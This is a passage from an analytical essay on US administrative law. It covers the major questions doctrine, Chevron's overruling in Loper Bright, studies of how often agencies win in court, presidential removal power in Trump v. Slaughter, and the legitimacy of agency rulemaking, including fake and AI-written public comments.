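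Biden v. Nebraska (2023) concerned a law that let the Secretary of Education "waive or modify" student loan rules in a national emergency. The Biden administration cited it as authority to cancel about $430 billion of debt after the COVID-19 pandemic. The same six justices held that the law did not authorise this. Writing for the majority, Roberts relied mainly on the ordinary meaning of "modify", which suggests a modest change, and used the doctrine to support that reading.

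Learning Resources tested the doctrine against a Republican president. A 1977 emergency powers law lets the president "regulate ... importation" to deal with a foreign threat. Donald Trump used it in 2025 to tax imports from nearly every country, and at one point the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. On February 20, 2026, the Court held six to three that the law does not authorise tariffs.

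Only three of the six justices in the majority, Chief Justice John Roberts, Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine. All six joined the part of Roberts's opinion that used ordinary methods of interpretation. They reasoned that "regulate" does not usually mean "tax", and that when Congress lets presidents set tariffs, it uses words such as "duty" and usually limits the tariffs' rate or duration. Kagan, writing for the other three justices in the majority, counted nine verbs and eleven kinds of transaction in the statute, which combine to give the president 99 powers. She found that, apart from the disputed one, none of these powers involves raising revenue.

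The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the doctrine now looks weaker, because nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests he would have decided differently without it. Barrett's separate opinion also makes it look weaker. She treats the doctrine as part of ordinary reading, since a sensible reader expects Congress to make the biggest decisions itself. Gorsuch treats it as a safeguard against presidents who exploit vague words to take power from Congress, and would require clear language even where that isn't the most natural way to read the statute. Barrett objects that if the Constitution allows Congress to give a power away, judges should not interfere.

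Their disagreement matters for the democratic credentials of regulation. Barrett's version requires courts to determine what Congress authorised, so it can only strengthen the link between a regulation and the statute behind it. Under Gorsuch's version, a court may reject a power that Congress did grant, because Congress granted it in general terms.

The justices' votes also give some reason for suspicion. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito had applied the doctrine to Democratic administrations but would have upheld Trump's tariffs, partly because the tariffs concerned foreign affairs. Gorsuch accused Kagan and her colleagues of reading broad words generously for Joe Biden and strictly for Trump. The Regulatory Review finds that charge odd, since judges often read some broad statutes more expansively than others when the contexts differ. That is a fair answer, and it would also apply to some of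 what the dissenters did.

By the time of the ruling, importers had paid more than $200 billion in tariffs. An AI system preparing customs forms in 2025 would have had to include the tariffs, though it turned out that Congress had never authorised them.

### Chevron deference and its end

Most disputes about agency power are too small for the major questions doctrine. From 1984 to 2024, courts settled many of them under Chevron U.S.A. Inc. v. Natural Resources Defense Council. That case concerned the Clean Air Act, which required a permit for new or modified "stationary sources" of pollution in areas with dirty air. The Reagan administration's EPA let states treat a whole factory as one source, so a company could add a polluting machine without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. Environmentalists said each machine was a source.

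Under the Court's method, a judge first asked whether Congress had settled the question and, if so, followed what Congress said. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even if another seemed better. In Chevron, the Court found that Congress had not settled what counted as a source and that the EPA's reading was reasonable.

Justice John Paul Stevens defended judicial deference to agencies on democratic grounds. Choosing between two reasonable readings of a statute often means choosing a policy. Agencies are not directly accountable to the people, but the president is, and an agency may properly follow a newly elected president's policies. Federal judges have no constituency, so Stevens thought they should leave such choices to officials who answer to one.

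Critics replied that the people had elected Congress to write the statute, and that its meaning should not change with the presidency. The three reversals on net neutrality are the usual example, but they may not be typical. Lisa Schultz Bressman and Kevin Stack studied what agencies did after the federal appeals court in Washington upheld their readings under Chevron. Vanderbilt Law School's *The Myth of Regulatory Whiplash* reports that agencies rarely reversed themselves.

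The Court overruled Chevron in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024). Herring fishermen had challenged a rule that made them pay for government-approved observers on their boats. The statute did not clearly require or forbid this payment. Roberts relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires courts to "decide all relevant questions of law". Judges must now find the best reading of a statute rather than accept a merely reasonable one.

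Agencies still have some leeway. Sometimes the best reading of a statute is that Congress gave the agency discretion, for example by letting it define a term or do what is "appropriate". The court then checks that the agency stayed within the limits of that discretion and used it reasonably. Under Skidmore v. Swift & Co. (1944), judges may also give weight to an agency's view if it is thorough, consistent and well reasoned. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron’s End* (2025) reported that appeals courts were already diverging on how much weight to give.

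Roberts also wrote that the Court was not reopening cases decided under Chevron. Rulings that a specific agency action was lawful, including Chevron's own ruling on factories, remain precedents, and their reliance on the old method is not enough reason to overrule them. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) defends Loper Bright but acknowledges that this left several questions open. It is unclear whether such a precedent protects only the particular regulation or also the reading of the statute behind it, and whether Roberts meant to include rulings by appeals courts.

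The answer could determine what happens when an agency changes its interpretation of a law. In Babbitt v. Sweet Home (1995), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that destroying an endangered animal's habitat can count as "harming" the animal. The Trump administration argues that the Court found this reading permissible but not required, so the government may now adopt another.

### How often agencies win in court

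Barnett and Walker's *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (2017) examined 1,558 agency readings of statutes that federal appeals courts reviewed from 2003 to 2013 in decisions that mentioned Chevron. Agencies won 77.4 percent of the time when the court applied Chevron deference and 53.6 percent when it did not. An earlier study by William Eskridge and Lauren Baer found much smaller differences in the Supreme Court.

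| How the court reviewed the agency's reading | Agency wins, appeals courts, 2003–2013 | Agency wins, Supreme Court, 1984–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Chevron deference | 77.4% | 76.2% |
| Weight according to persuasiveness (Skidmore) | 56.0% | 73.5% |
| No deference | 38.5% | 66.0% |

Agencies' advantage under Chevron came mostly from its second step. Appeals courts that applied Chevron decided 30 percent of the disputes at the first step, and agencies won 39 percent of those. Agencies won 93.8 percent of the disputes that reached the second step.

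These figures do not prove that deference caused the wins. Judges had some choice about which method to use, and one who thought an agency plainly wrong could say that the statute was clear or that Chevron did not apply. *Deference Realities* (Stiglitz 2026) therefore compared periods, using language models to analyse about 500,000 published decisions since 1875 and checking the results against cases that experts had coded by hand. Agencies won about 60 percent of their cases in the appeals courts both before 1937, when judges supposedly deferred least, and under Chevron. Closer comparisons of the years around 1984, allowing for changes in judges and agencies, also found that Chevron had little or no effect in those courts.

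Agencies may have responded to Chevron with bolder readings of statutes, which would hide its effect on how often they won. Stiglitz's model suggests that some of the effect would still be visible. His preferred explanation is that judges lack the time to study most regulatory disputes from scratch, so they lean towards the agency under any doctrine. In the few cases they care about, they can usually avoid deferring.

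The evidence since *Loper Bright* is still thin. *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) counts 91 lower court cases from the first 14 months. Agencies won 52, or 57 percent. They won 16 of the 18 cases where the court found that Congress had given them discretion, but only four of the 19 where it found the statute clear. Older precedents settled five cases in the agencies' favour.

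Goodwin and Holm, who work for a group that supports stronger regulation, compare the 57 percent with rates above 70 percent under Chevron. The drop may be real, but with so few cases, chance alone could shift the figure by about ten points either way, and the count does not separate appeals courts from trial courts. In January 2026 a Justice Department lawyer said appeals courts had mostly upheld agencies since the ruling (Lucero, 2026, *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says*). The department defends agencies in court, so it has an interest in calling the change small.

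Win rates also weight every case equally. A routine deportation appeal counts as much as a challenge to a national climate rule, so a doctrine could determine the outcomes of the most important cases and still leave the average almost unchanged.

### Whether the power goes to Congress or to judges

Kagan's dissents are the main reply to these arguments. In West Virginia, she wrote that the Court had put itself in charge of climate policy in place of Congress and the expert agency. In Loper Bright, she accused the majority of "judicial hubris" for claiming decisions that Congress had left to agencies. On her view, these doctrines take power from officials who work under an elected president and give it to unelected judges. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, by contrast, calls Loper Bright a "democratic and constitutional corrective" because it holds agencies to what Congress enacted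 and makes legislators take responsibility for the law.

For ambiguous statutes, Kagan has the better argument. If a statute has two reasonable readings, Congress enacted the same words whoever chooses the reading. Under Chevron the agency chose, and now a court does. Congress can overrule either one by passing a statute, so its position has not improved much. Congress is also worse off in one way, because a new president can change an agency's policy, while a court's reading may last for decades.

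It also matters which judges decide. Bloomberg Law's *Growing Judicial Polarization Complicates NLRB’s Court Tests* found that the National Labor Relations Board won 62 percent of its cases before panels of judges appointed only by Republican presidents, nearly 30 percent below its rate before panels appointed only by Democrats. Differences in the cases may explain part of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. When judges have to choose the best reading of a statute, they are likely to make some of the political choices that Chevron left to agencies.

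The major questions cases are less favourable to Kagan. Both houses of Congress voted to cancel the Clean Power Plan in 2015 and the student debt plan in 2023, but Barack Obama and Joe Biden vetoed the resolutions. In October 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 47 to end the emergency behind Trump's worldwide tariffs, but House leaders prevented a vote. The Court therefore stopped two policies that both houses had recently opposed and a third that the Senate had opposed. Kagan could answer that a vetoed resolution is not law, and that the question was what an earlier Congress had authorised. She would be right about the law, but the votes make it harder to say that the rulings took these decisions away from elected legislators.

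These votes also show how hard it is for Congress to take back power it has given away. Roberts pointed out in Learning Resources that Congress could have ended the tariff emergency only with enough votes to override a veto. The courts helped create that problem. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let the two houses end an emergency without the president's signature, but Congress changed the law after the Supreme Court held in Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Chadha (1983) that it could not use such shortcuts. If a court wrongly reads a statute as granting a power, the president can use it and veto its repeal, whereas if the court wrongly denies the power, the president needs only enough votes in Congress to pass a bill granting it. This is a good democratic reason to be cautious about reading huge powers into vague words.

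This argument, however, assumes that Congress is able to act. It was in 1935, when the Supreme Court applied the nondelegation doctrine in Panama Refining and returned a decision to elected legislators. Less than seven weeks later, Congress passed the Connally Hot Oil Act, which itself banned the shipments that Congress had previously left to the president. But Roosevelt's party then held more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses, which no party has held since the 1960s. After West Virginia, Congress neither gave the EPA the power it had claimed nor set emission limits for power plants itself. A narrowly divided Congress may leave such a decision unmade, which leaves in place whatever the court's reading of the old statute allows.

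Congress could still restore Chevron by ordinary statute, because Loper Bright interprets the Administrative Procedure Act, not the Constitution. Members have introduced bills to do so, and others earlier introduced bills to abolish Chevron, but none has become law. A nondelegation ruling would be harder for Congress to undo. It could pass a more detailed statute, as it did in 1935, but it could not decide by ordinary legislation that the original was detailed enough.

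## Three grounds for the legitimacy of agencies: expertise, presidential control and public deliberation

Judges use the nondelegation doctrine, the major questions doctrine and Loper Bright to keep agencies close to what Congress enacted. These efforts rest on a simple account of how regulation can be democratic, which Richard Stewart described in *The Reformation of American Administrative Law* (1975). In this account, the agency is a "transmission belt" that carries the legislature's instructions to particular cases. Voters elect the legislature, which instructs the agency, and courts check that the agency follows those instructions. If agencies did only this, a regulation would get its democratic credentials from the statute and need none of its own.

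*Administrative Law in the Twenty-First Century* (Stewart, 2003) traces the model to the railroad commissions that legislatures set up from the late nineteenth century. Before such a commission fixed a rate, it held a hearing much like a trial, and a court could then check its findings and its authority under the statute. The model failed when Congress gave agencies very broad powers during the New Deal. For example, Congress told the FCC to license broadcasters in the public interest. When two applicants wanted the same frequency, the FCC could follow that instruction by choosing either one, so the instruction could not justify the choice.

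Scholars have since looked beyond the statute to justify such choices. Some rely on the expertise of the people who make them, some on supervision by an elected president, and some on public participation in the process.

### Expertise

James Landis made the best-known case for expertise in *The Administrative Process* (1938). He had helped write the Securities Act of 1933, served on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. As Stewart recounts, Landis compared regulators to business managers. Markets had broken down, and regulators had to restore industries to health while protecting the public. He thought that these goals were implicit in the New Deal statutes and that officials with experience and professional discipline would know how to pursue them, so he saw only a limited role for courts.

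Congress often protected such officials from politics. The FTC, which it created in 1914, has five commissioners who serve seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. Until 2026 the law let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Congress wanted commissioners to build experience, keep policy fairly steady across elections, and treat companies alike whether or not they had supported the president.

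In practice, agencies could fall well short of this. Justice Gorsuch's concurrence in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) describes how William Humphrey, a former congressman who had lost a race for the Senate, joined the FTC in 1925. His main qualification seems to have been loyalty to the Republican Party, perhaps along with his ties to lumber companies that an FTC investigation had embarrassed. Landis also lost some of his confidence in agencies. In a 1960 report to President-elect John F. Kennedy, he complained of delays and weak appointments. By his account, the Federal Power Commission would not catch up with its natural gas cases until 2043, even if it tripled its staff.

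The main objection is that rules involve choices between values, and better appointments would not answer it. Scientists can estimate how many asthma attacks a country would prevent by limiting ozone in the air to 70 parts per billion instead of 75, but they cannot determine by experiment how many attacks it should tolerate. Gorsuch makes the same point about policymaking by experts in general. Rodriguez and Weingast (2015) call the idea of the neutral, technocratic New Deal agency "no longer tenable".

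Expertise is a good reason to believe an agency's findings of fact, but it isn't a democratic credential. If knowledge alone gave rules authority, Americans would owe the same deference to rules made by equally well-informed Canadian regulators. Landis claimed a democratic basis for his experts, writing that the bureaucracy would draw its vigour from "the stream of democratic desires". But the protections that kept presidents from interfering with commissioners also made it harder for voters to influence them.

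### Control by an elected president

Jerry Mashaw, a law professor at Yale, argued in *Prodelegation* (1985) that delegating broad powers to agencies can make government more responsive to voters. People often choose a member of Congress for the benefits the member can bring to the district, but they choose a president mainly for general policy. If Congress wrote every detail into a statute, policy would stay the same until a later Congress could agree to change it. A vague statute lets policy change when voters elect a new president. On this argument, the FCC's reversals on net neutrality are a sign that delegation makes policy responsive to voters.

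*Presidential Administration* (Kagan, 2001) describes how presidents came to use this power. Kagan, who later joined the Supreme Court, wrote it after working in Bill Clinton's White House. In 1981 Ronald Reagan ordered agencies to send major rules to the White House budget office with an analysis of their costs and benefits. Clinton kept a version of this review. He also sent agency heads formal directives and presented the results to the public as his own. In 1996, for example, he announced a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule against marketing cigarettes to children.

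Kagan argued that this kind of control makes regulation more transparent and responsive, because the public can see who is responsible. She thought that when Congress gives a power to an official in an ordinary executive agency, courts should usually read the statute as letting the president direct that official. But she accepted that Congress could place other agencies beyond the president's control.

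A president's support also could not make up for a missing statute. In 2000 the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that Congress had not given the FDA power over tobacco. The agency's cigarette rule therefore failed, even though voters knew it was the president's policy. Congress granted the power in 2009.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Donald Trump went further than Kagan and claimed control of the independent agencies as well. His executive order of February 18, 2025, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025), required them to submit significant rules to the White House before publishing them. It also made the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general binding on all executive branch employees. The order's stated reason was that the people elect the president, so officials with great power should answer to him.

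The next month Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the FTC's only remaining Democratic commissioners, without accusing either of misconduct. Slaughter sued, and precedent supported her. Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey from the same agency in 1933, and in Humphrey's Executor v. United States (1935) the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the limits on the president's power to remove commissioners.

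On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three and overruled Humphrey's Executor. Chief Justice Roberts began with Article II of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one president. The framers had seen state governors who could act only with a council's consent, and wanted a single person whom the public could hold responsible. Roberts reasoned that the president must be able to dismiss other officers because they are there to assist the president. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. Roberts treated all of this as executive power, so voters should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire" if officials use it badly.

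Roberts drew on a 1789 debate in which James Madison described a "chain of dependence" from the lowest officials up to the president, and from the president to the community. This chain resembles the German chain of legitimation but is stricter. In Germany a detailed statute can help legitimise an official whom no minister can dismiss, whereas for Roberts an official who exercises executive power must be removable, whatever the statute says.

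Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, agreed that it is valuable for officials to answer to the president. But she thought the Constitution also leaves room for stability and impartial administration, and that elected politicians should decide how to balance these goals. Presidents already influenced the FTC by naming its chair and helping to set its budget, and its priorities had changed with each administration. A power to fire commissioners at will also undermines other safeguards, such as the law limiting each party to three seats, because the president can dismiss everyone from the other party. By the time of the ruling, the FTC had only two members, both Republicans.

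Sotomayor also objected to the ruling itself on democratic grounds. Congress had created dozens of agencies with this design, and more than a dozen presidents had accepted it. The Court has now taken that option away from elected politicians. Roberts would answer that voters gain a president they can hold responsible. But Bickel's difficulty applies to this ruling as much as to any other that strikes down a statute.

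Gorsuch voted with the majority but worried about the result. Congress may have given these agencies so much power only because it expected the president not to control them. The FTC, for instance, can define and prohibit "unfair" business practices. A president can now use the powers of many such agencies together against a disfavoured company. Since a president could veto any attempt by Congress to take these powers back, Gorsuch wants courts to enforce the nondelegation doctrine.

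A president can also stop an agency from working by firing its members. The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court's Reckless Hubris* notes that some agencies cannot act without a minimum number of members, so removing enough of them leaves the law unenforced. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could require more than a bare majority of commissioners to approve a decision. That would give members of the minority party some say, but only while the president kept them in office.

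The Regulatory Review's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion* (2026) calls the consequences of *Slaughter* mixed and potentially troubling, but welcomes a president's ability to oversee independent agencies' rules. The ruling makes those rules easier to trace to an elected official, but weaker evidence of what experts think when they are free to disagree with the president. Nay wanted the independence of agencies protected, and *Slaughter* makes that harder.

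### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the Court let the Federal Reserve keep its independence. Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, over allegations of mortgage fraud before she took office. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), five justices held that this protection is constitutional and that Cook was entitled to notice and a hearing. The Court did not decide whether Trump had good cause to remove her, and she stays in office while her case continues.

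Roberts wrote this opinion too. He argued that the Federal Reserve follows the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, to which early Congresses gave considerable independence. Justice Thomas disputed this history in dissent, and The Regulatory Review's commentary on Slaughter finds him more convincing. Both read the history as showing that Congress designed the Federal Reserve as a regulator much like the commissions whose independence the Court had just ended. Justice Barrett, also dissenting, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings.

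Keeping politicians away from interest rates makes practical sense, because a president facing an election may want cheap credit now even though the inflation comes later. But a president may also be tempted to be lenient with a nuclear plant or a bank that employs many voters. Early Congresses left a precedent for insulating a national bank but not a nuclear regulator, so the line the Court draws is based more on history than on the risk of political interference.

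The Federal Reserve's position remains open to democratic correction. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, quotes Justice Kavanaugh's view that any change to the governors' protection must come "through the legislative process". Congress could therefore give the president more control over interest rates by ordinary statute, although it cannot restore the FTC's old independence that way.

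### Whether one election can authorise thousands of rules

Trump won the 2024 election with just under half of the popular vote, and agencies issued more than 2,400 final rules the following year. Voters could not approve some of those rules and reject others, and most voters had probably never heard of any of them. But Mashaw's argument depends only on the claim that voters choose a general direction and the president then makes agencies follow it.

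The claim is reasonable for a policy that was part of the campaign. Trump promised higher tariffs before the election, so voters had some chance to judge the idea, although the Supreme Court later held that Congress had not authorised the tariffs he imposed. The claim is much weaker for a rule about fishing seasons or hospital paperwork. Kagan herself wrote that no president could supervise such a broad range of activity, and presumably none would want to. The White House formally reviews only the more significant rules, and its staff, rather than the president, do nearly all of that work.

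Presidential control can also be hard for voters to see. Clinton announced the rules he was proud of, but a president is less likely to publicize a rule that White House staff have quietly weakened. Strauss (2021) objects to concentrating decisions in an "opaque, political presidency". Lisa Schultz Bressman and Michael Vandenbergh surveyed former senior EPA officials in 2006, who generally thought the White House was less open to public view than their own agency. These officials had reason to prefer their agency's methods, but they had also seen the process from the inside.

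Roberts's point about knowing whom to fire has a further problem in a president's second term. The Constitution bars a third term, so voters cannot vote out the person responsible and can only vote against the president's party.

Matthews (2019) draws on democratic theorists who think such complaints rest on too high a standard for citizens and institutions. If democracy requires only that voters can regularly and peacefully replace their rulers, presidential control meets the requirement well, since a new president can change policy at most agencies. But voters can replace legislators too, and legislators at least vote on the words of a statute. An election can authorise a few prominent regulations in advance, but for the rest it mainly gives voters a chance to correct them.

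Bressman (2003) criticised scholars for concentrating on accountability and neglecting the problem of arbitrary decisions. An agency can do what the president wants and still have no good reason for its decision. People who look to public deliberation for legitimacy want agencies to have good reasons for their decisions and to give those reasons.

### Public deliberation

Law professor Mark Seidenfeld defended agencies on democratic grounds in *A Civic Republican Justification for the Bureaucratic State* (1992). Civic republicans think citizens should make policy by discussing the common good, not just by adding up private interests. Seidenfeld thought Congress bargained too much to do this well and courts were too far removed from the public's values. He argued that agencies have more time than Congress to weigh arguments and that, unlike courts, they must listen to anyone who comments and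 are supervised by elected politicians.

The philosopher Henry Richardson addressed the problem of values in *Democratic Autonomy* (2002). A statute may require an agency to pursue safe workplaces and a healthy economy without specifying how to combine them. Officials then have to reason about what the goals mean as well as how to reach them. Richardson thought that if they do this alone, they dominate the public by imposing their own ends on it. He proposed bringing citizens into the reasoning, so that rulemaking becomes one of the ways the public works out what it wants. Richardson answers the objection to expertise better than Landis could, because he accepts that regulators make value choices and asks them to make those choices in public.

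Since the 1960s and 1970s, courts have given these ideals some legal force. Stewart explains that courts opened agency proceedings to environmental and consumer groups as well as regulated companies, and required agencies to answer the important points those groups raised. In United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products Corp. (1977), a federal appeals court refused to enforce an FDA rule against a processor of smoked whitefish. The FDA had not answered commenters' warning that the heating the rule required to prevent botulism would make whitefish impossible to sell.

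Courts can also restrain a president by requiring agencies to explain their decisions. In 1981 Reagan's highway safety agency cancelled a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars because it feared that drivers would detach the belts. In Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously sent the decision back because the agency had never explained why it did not require airbags alone. Four justices added that a change of administration is a perfectly reasonable basis for an agency to reconsider a rule's costs and benefits. Kagan later proposed that courts demand less explanation when a president has openly taken responsibility for a decision. Seidenfeld and Richardson would have reason to resist this, since a president can take responsibility for a decision without justifying it.

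### Who comments, and with what effect

Anyone may take part in notice and comment, but most of the comments that shape ordinary rules come from organisations with money at stake. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied about 1,700 comments on federal rules from 1994 to 2001. Businesses and their associations sent more than half, and agencies tended to change their rules as those commenters wanted. The study found no similar effect for other groups.

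Much of the influence on agency rules comes before the public sees a proposal. Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters (2011) examined 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution. While drafting a rule, the agency had an average of 84 recorded contacts with industry, such as meetings, calls and letters, and fewer than one with public interest groups. Industry then sent about 81 percent of the formal comments. Roughly half of the rules received no comments from public interest groups.

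These findings do not prove that agencies favour business unfairly. A company knows its own factories, and an agency ought to change a rule when a comment shows that it won't work. The smoked-fish processors, for example, were businesses with a good point. But an agency that hears detailed arguments from one side will find it easier to answer that side's objections. Groups that speak for the general public do not fully solve this problem because, as Stewart notes, they appoint themselves, and the people they claim to represent may have no way to hold them to account.

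The evidence therefore does little to support the idea that notice and comment lets the public govern itself. It better supports the narrower claim that the procedure catches mistakes and forces agencies to explain themselves. Even this is useful, because an agency that expects hard questions may drop a weak proposal before publishing it. Studies of published proposals will miss that effect.

### Fake and AI-written comments

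In 2017 the FCC received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign for repeal funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million of the fakes, and the firms it hired often attached people's names without their consent. A 19-year-old college student used software to submit another 7.7 million in favour of net neutrality under invented names.

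Ryan Singel, a researcher at Stanford, identified about 800,000 comments that did not appear to be form letters or duplicates. Nearly all of them opposed the repeal, but the FCC adopted it anyway by three votes to two. The agency was not obliged to follow the majority of commenters, who choose to take part and may not resemble the public as a whole. It also needs to respond to an argument only once, however many comments repeat it.

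AI can write many comments that are not copies of one another. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a language model to submit 1,001 comments on an Idaho health-care proposal to a federal website, more than half of all the comments received. He then told the agency and withdrew them. People he tested on a sample did about as well as guessing at telling the machine's comments from human ones, and language models have improved a great deal since then.

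Organised campaigns now use such tools. In June 2025 Southern California's air quality agency voted seven to five to reject rules to discourage the sale of gas furnaces and water heaters. The Los Angeles Times later reported that more than 20,000 comments against the rules had come through an AI-powered advocacy platform. When the agency contacted a few of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written to it. The number of comments might have affected how much opposition board members thought they faced, though the rules also had plenty of real opponents.

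How much harm this does depends on what comments are for. If an agency reads them for facts and arguments, a sound point is useful whoever wrote it, and AI could help people who cannot afford a lawyer to make one. It could also produce large numbers of plausible objections and invented studies that officials must spend time checking. If comments are supposed to show that citizens took part, a comment without a citizen behind it is worthless. The problem is most serious for Richardson's theory, in which rulemaking is a way for people to form a shared view of what they want.

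Legislators face the same problem. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to state legislators, some written by students and some by a language model. Legislators answered the model's emails only about two percentage points less often than the students'. But a bill still needs the votes of elected members, whereas a regulation that relies on public comments for its democratic credentials loses them if the comments are fake.

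### When the three grounds conflict

In 2011 EPA Administrator Lisa Jackson wanted to lower the national ozone limit from 75 to 70 parts per billion. Her agency's scientific advisers had recommended a limit between 60 and 70, and the EPA had taken public comments and held hearings. Obama asked her to withdraw the proposal, and publicly mentioned the burden of regulation on a recovering economy. The decision was strong on presidential control, since an elected president who would face voters the next year took responsibility for it, but weak on expertise. It also gave weight to costs, although the Supreme Court had held in 2001 that the Clean Air Act bars the EPA from considering them when it sets such limits. The EPA adopted 70 parts per billion in 2015.

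A decision to raise interest rates has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Economists at the Federal Reserve study the evidence, but the president cannot order a different result and the public has no formal chance to comment beforehand. The decision may affect more people than any regulation that year. Congress chose to accept weak presidential control and weak public deliberation in exchange for expert judgment.

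A rule can also fail when both the president and most public commenters support it. In 2024 the FTC banned nearly all noncompete agreements, which stop workers from leaving for a rival company. Joe Biden had encouraged the agency to act, and about 25,000 of the 26,000 comments it received favoured a ban. The agency's economists had also assembled research on how such agreements affect wages. A federal judge in Texas set the rule aside before it took effect, holding that Congress had not given the FTC the power to make it. In September 2025, with Trump in office, the agency dropped its appeal. Slaughter, whom a court had briefly returned to her seat, cast the only vote against dropping it.

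## Whether a legislature's silence endorses a court's reading

Congress has not passed a statute authorising a ban on noncompete agreements since the judge in Texas set aside the FTC's ban. Most members may agree with the judge, but they may also disagree with one another or have been busy with other things. Acquiescence is the inference that a legislature accepts a court's reading of a statute because it has not changed it. If the inference is sound, a precedent that survives long enough has the tacit consent of elected legislators, and its democratic credentials come close to those of a statute.

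### Baseball's antitrust exemption

Professional baseball is the best-known example. In Federal Baseball Club v. National League (1922), the Supreme Court unanimously held that federal antitrust law did not cover the baseball leagues, because staging games was not interstate commerce. By mid-century the Court took a much broader view of interstate commerce, and few lawyers would have defended the 1922 reasoning. But in Toolson v. New York Yankees (1953), the Court kept the exemption by seven votes to two. It noted that Congress had considered the ruling without changing the law, and that baseball had developed for 30 years on the understanding that it was exempt. The Court later refused to extend the exemption to boxing and football.

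Curt Flood, an outfielder for the St. Louis Cardinals, challenged baseball's antitrust exemption after the club traded him to Philadelphia in 1969 without consulting him. The "reserve clause" in players' contracts barred him from playing for any other major league team. He lost in Flood v. Kuhn (1972) by five votes to three. Justice Harry Blackmun conceded that baseball was interstate commerce and called its exemption an anomaly. But members of Congress had introduced more than 50 bills on baseball and antitrust law since Toolson, and the few that passed either house would have extended the exemption to other sports. Blackmun called this "positive inaction" and left any correction to Congress.

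The failed bills are better evidence than silence alone, because they show that legislators knew about the exemption. But Justice Thurgood Marshall, in dissent, attributed the bills' failure to the players' lack of political power. There were only about 600 major league players, he wrote, and the Court had weakened them politically by giving other athletes rights that baseball players lacked. Congress gave major league players the same antitrust rights as other athletes in the Curt Flood Act of 1998, 76 years after the original ruling. By then the players had won free agency through arbitration and the owners had agreed to join them in asking for the statute, so hardly anyone was left to oppose it.

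### Extra weight for readings of statutes

The Supreme Court is more reluctant to overrule its readings of statutes than its constitutional rulings, reasoning that Congress can correct a statutory reading by passing an ordinary law. That reluctance helped decide *Kimble et al. v. Marvel Entertainment, LLC* (2015). Stephen Kimble had patented a toy that let children shoot foam string from their palms like Spider-Man. Marvel bought the patent for about half a million dollars plus 3 percent of future sales, with no end date. Neither side knew about *Brulotte v. Thys Co.* (1964), in which the Court had barred royalties for using a patent after it expires. When Marvel discovered *Brulotte*, it went to court to stop paying, and Kimble asked the justices to overrule the precedent.

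Writing for six justices, Kagan accepted the economists' view that such royalties often don't harm competition, but she refused to overrule Brulotte. She described the Court's readings of statutes as "balls tossed into Congress's court", for Congress to accept or not. Congress had repeatedly amended the patent laws since 1964, including the section Brulotte relied on, and in the late 1980s it had declined to pass bills that would have replaced the Brulotte rule. Kagan took this as further support for keeping the rule.

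Justice Alito, dissenting, called Brulotte "a bald act of policymaking" that had little to do with the words of the Patent Act. He also doubted that Congress would fix it, writing that passing legislation "is no easy task".

Kagan's opinion combines a claim about what Congress thinks with a claim about whose job it is to set patent policy. The law professor Lawrence Marshall separated the two claims in *Let Congress Do It*. He doubted that Congress's silence shows approval, but thought the Court should never overrule its own readings of statutes, because Congress would then know that nobody else would correct them. That may be a sensible way to divide the work between the two institutions. But under such a rule, a precedent's survival doesn't show that Congress consents to it, since the Court would leave it in place even if every legislator opposed it.

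In *Relative Stare Decisis*, Coan (2025) writes that every current justice accepts some version of the extra weight given to precedents that interpret statutes, but he thinks they apply it carelessly. Statutory readings may be easier to override than constitutional rulings on average, but a particular reading can still be nearly impossible to override. Coan compares the Court's reasoning to estimating the height of Muggsy Bogues, who stood five feet three, from the fact that basketball players are taller than baseball players. He would keep a version of the doctrine, partly because a reading that survives the possibility of override may reflect accumulated wisdom. How much wisdom it reflects depends on how likely Congress was to override it if it was wrong.

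The justices also apply the extra weight unevenly. They overruled Chevron in 2024 even though Congress had left it in place for 40 years. Kagan objected that Congress could have changed it at any time.

### The argument in Johnson v. Transportation Agency

The justices argued about acquiescence most directly in Johnson v. Transportation Agency (1987). Santa Clara County had promoted Diane Joyce to road dispatcher over Paul Johnson, who had scored 75 to her 73 in an interview. A county plan allowed it to consider sex when filling jobs that few women held. In United Steelworkers v. Weber (1979), the Court had read the Civil Rights Act to permit similar voluntary plans for Black workers, and it now ruled against Johnson by six votes to three.

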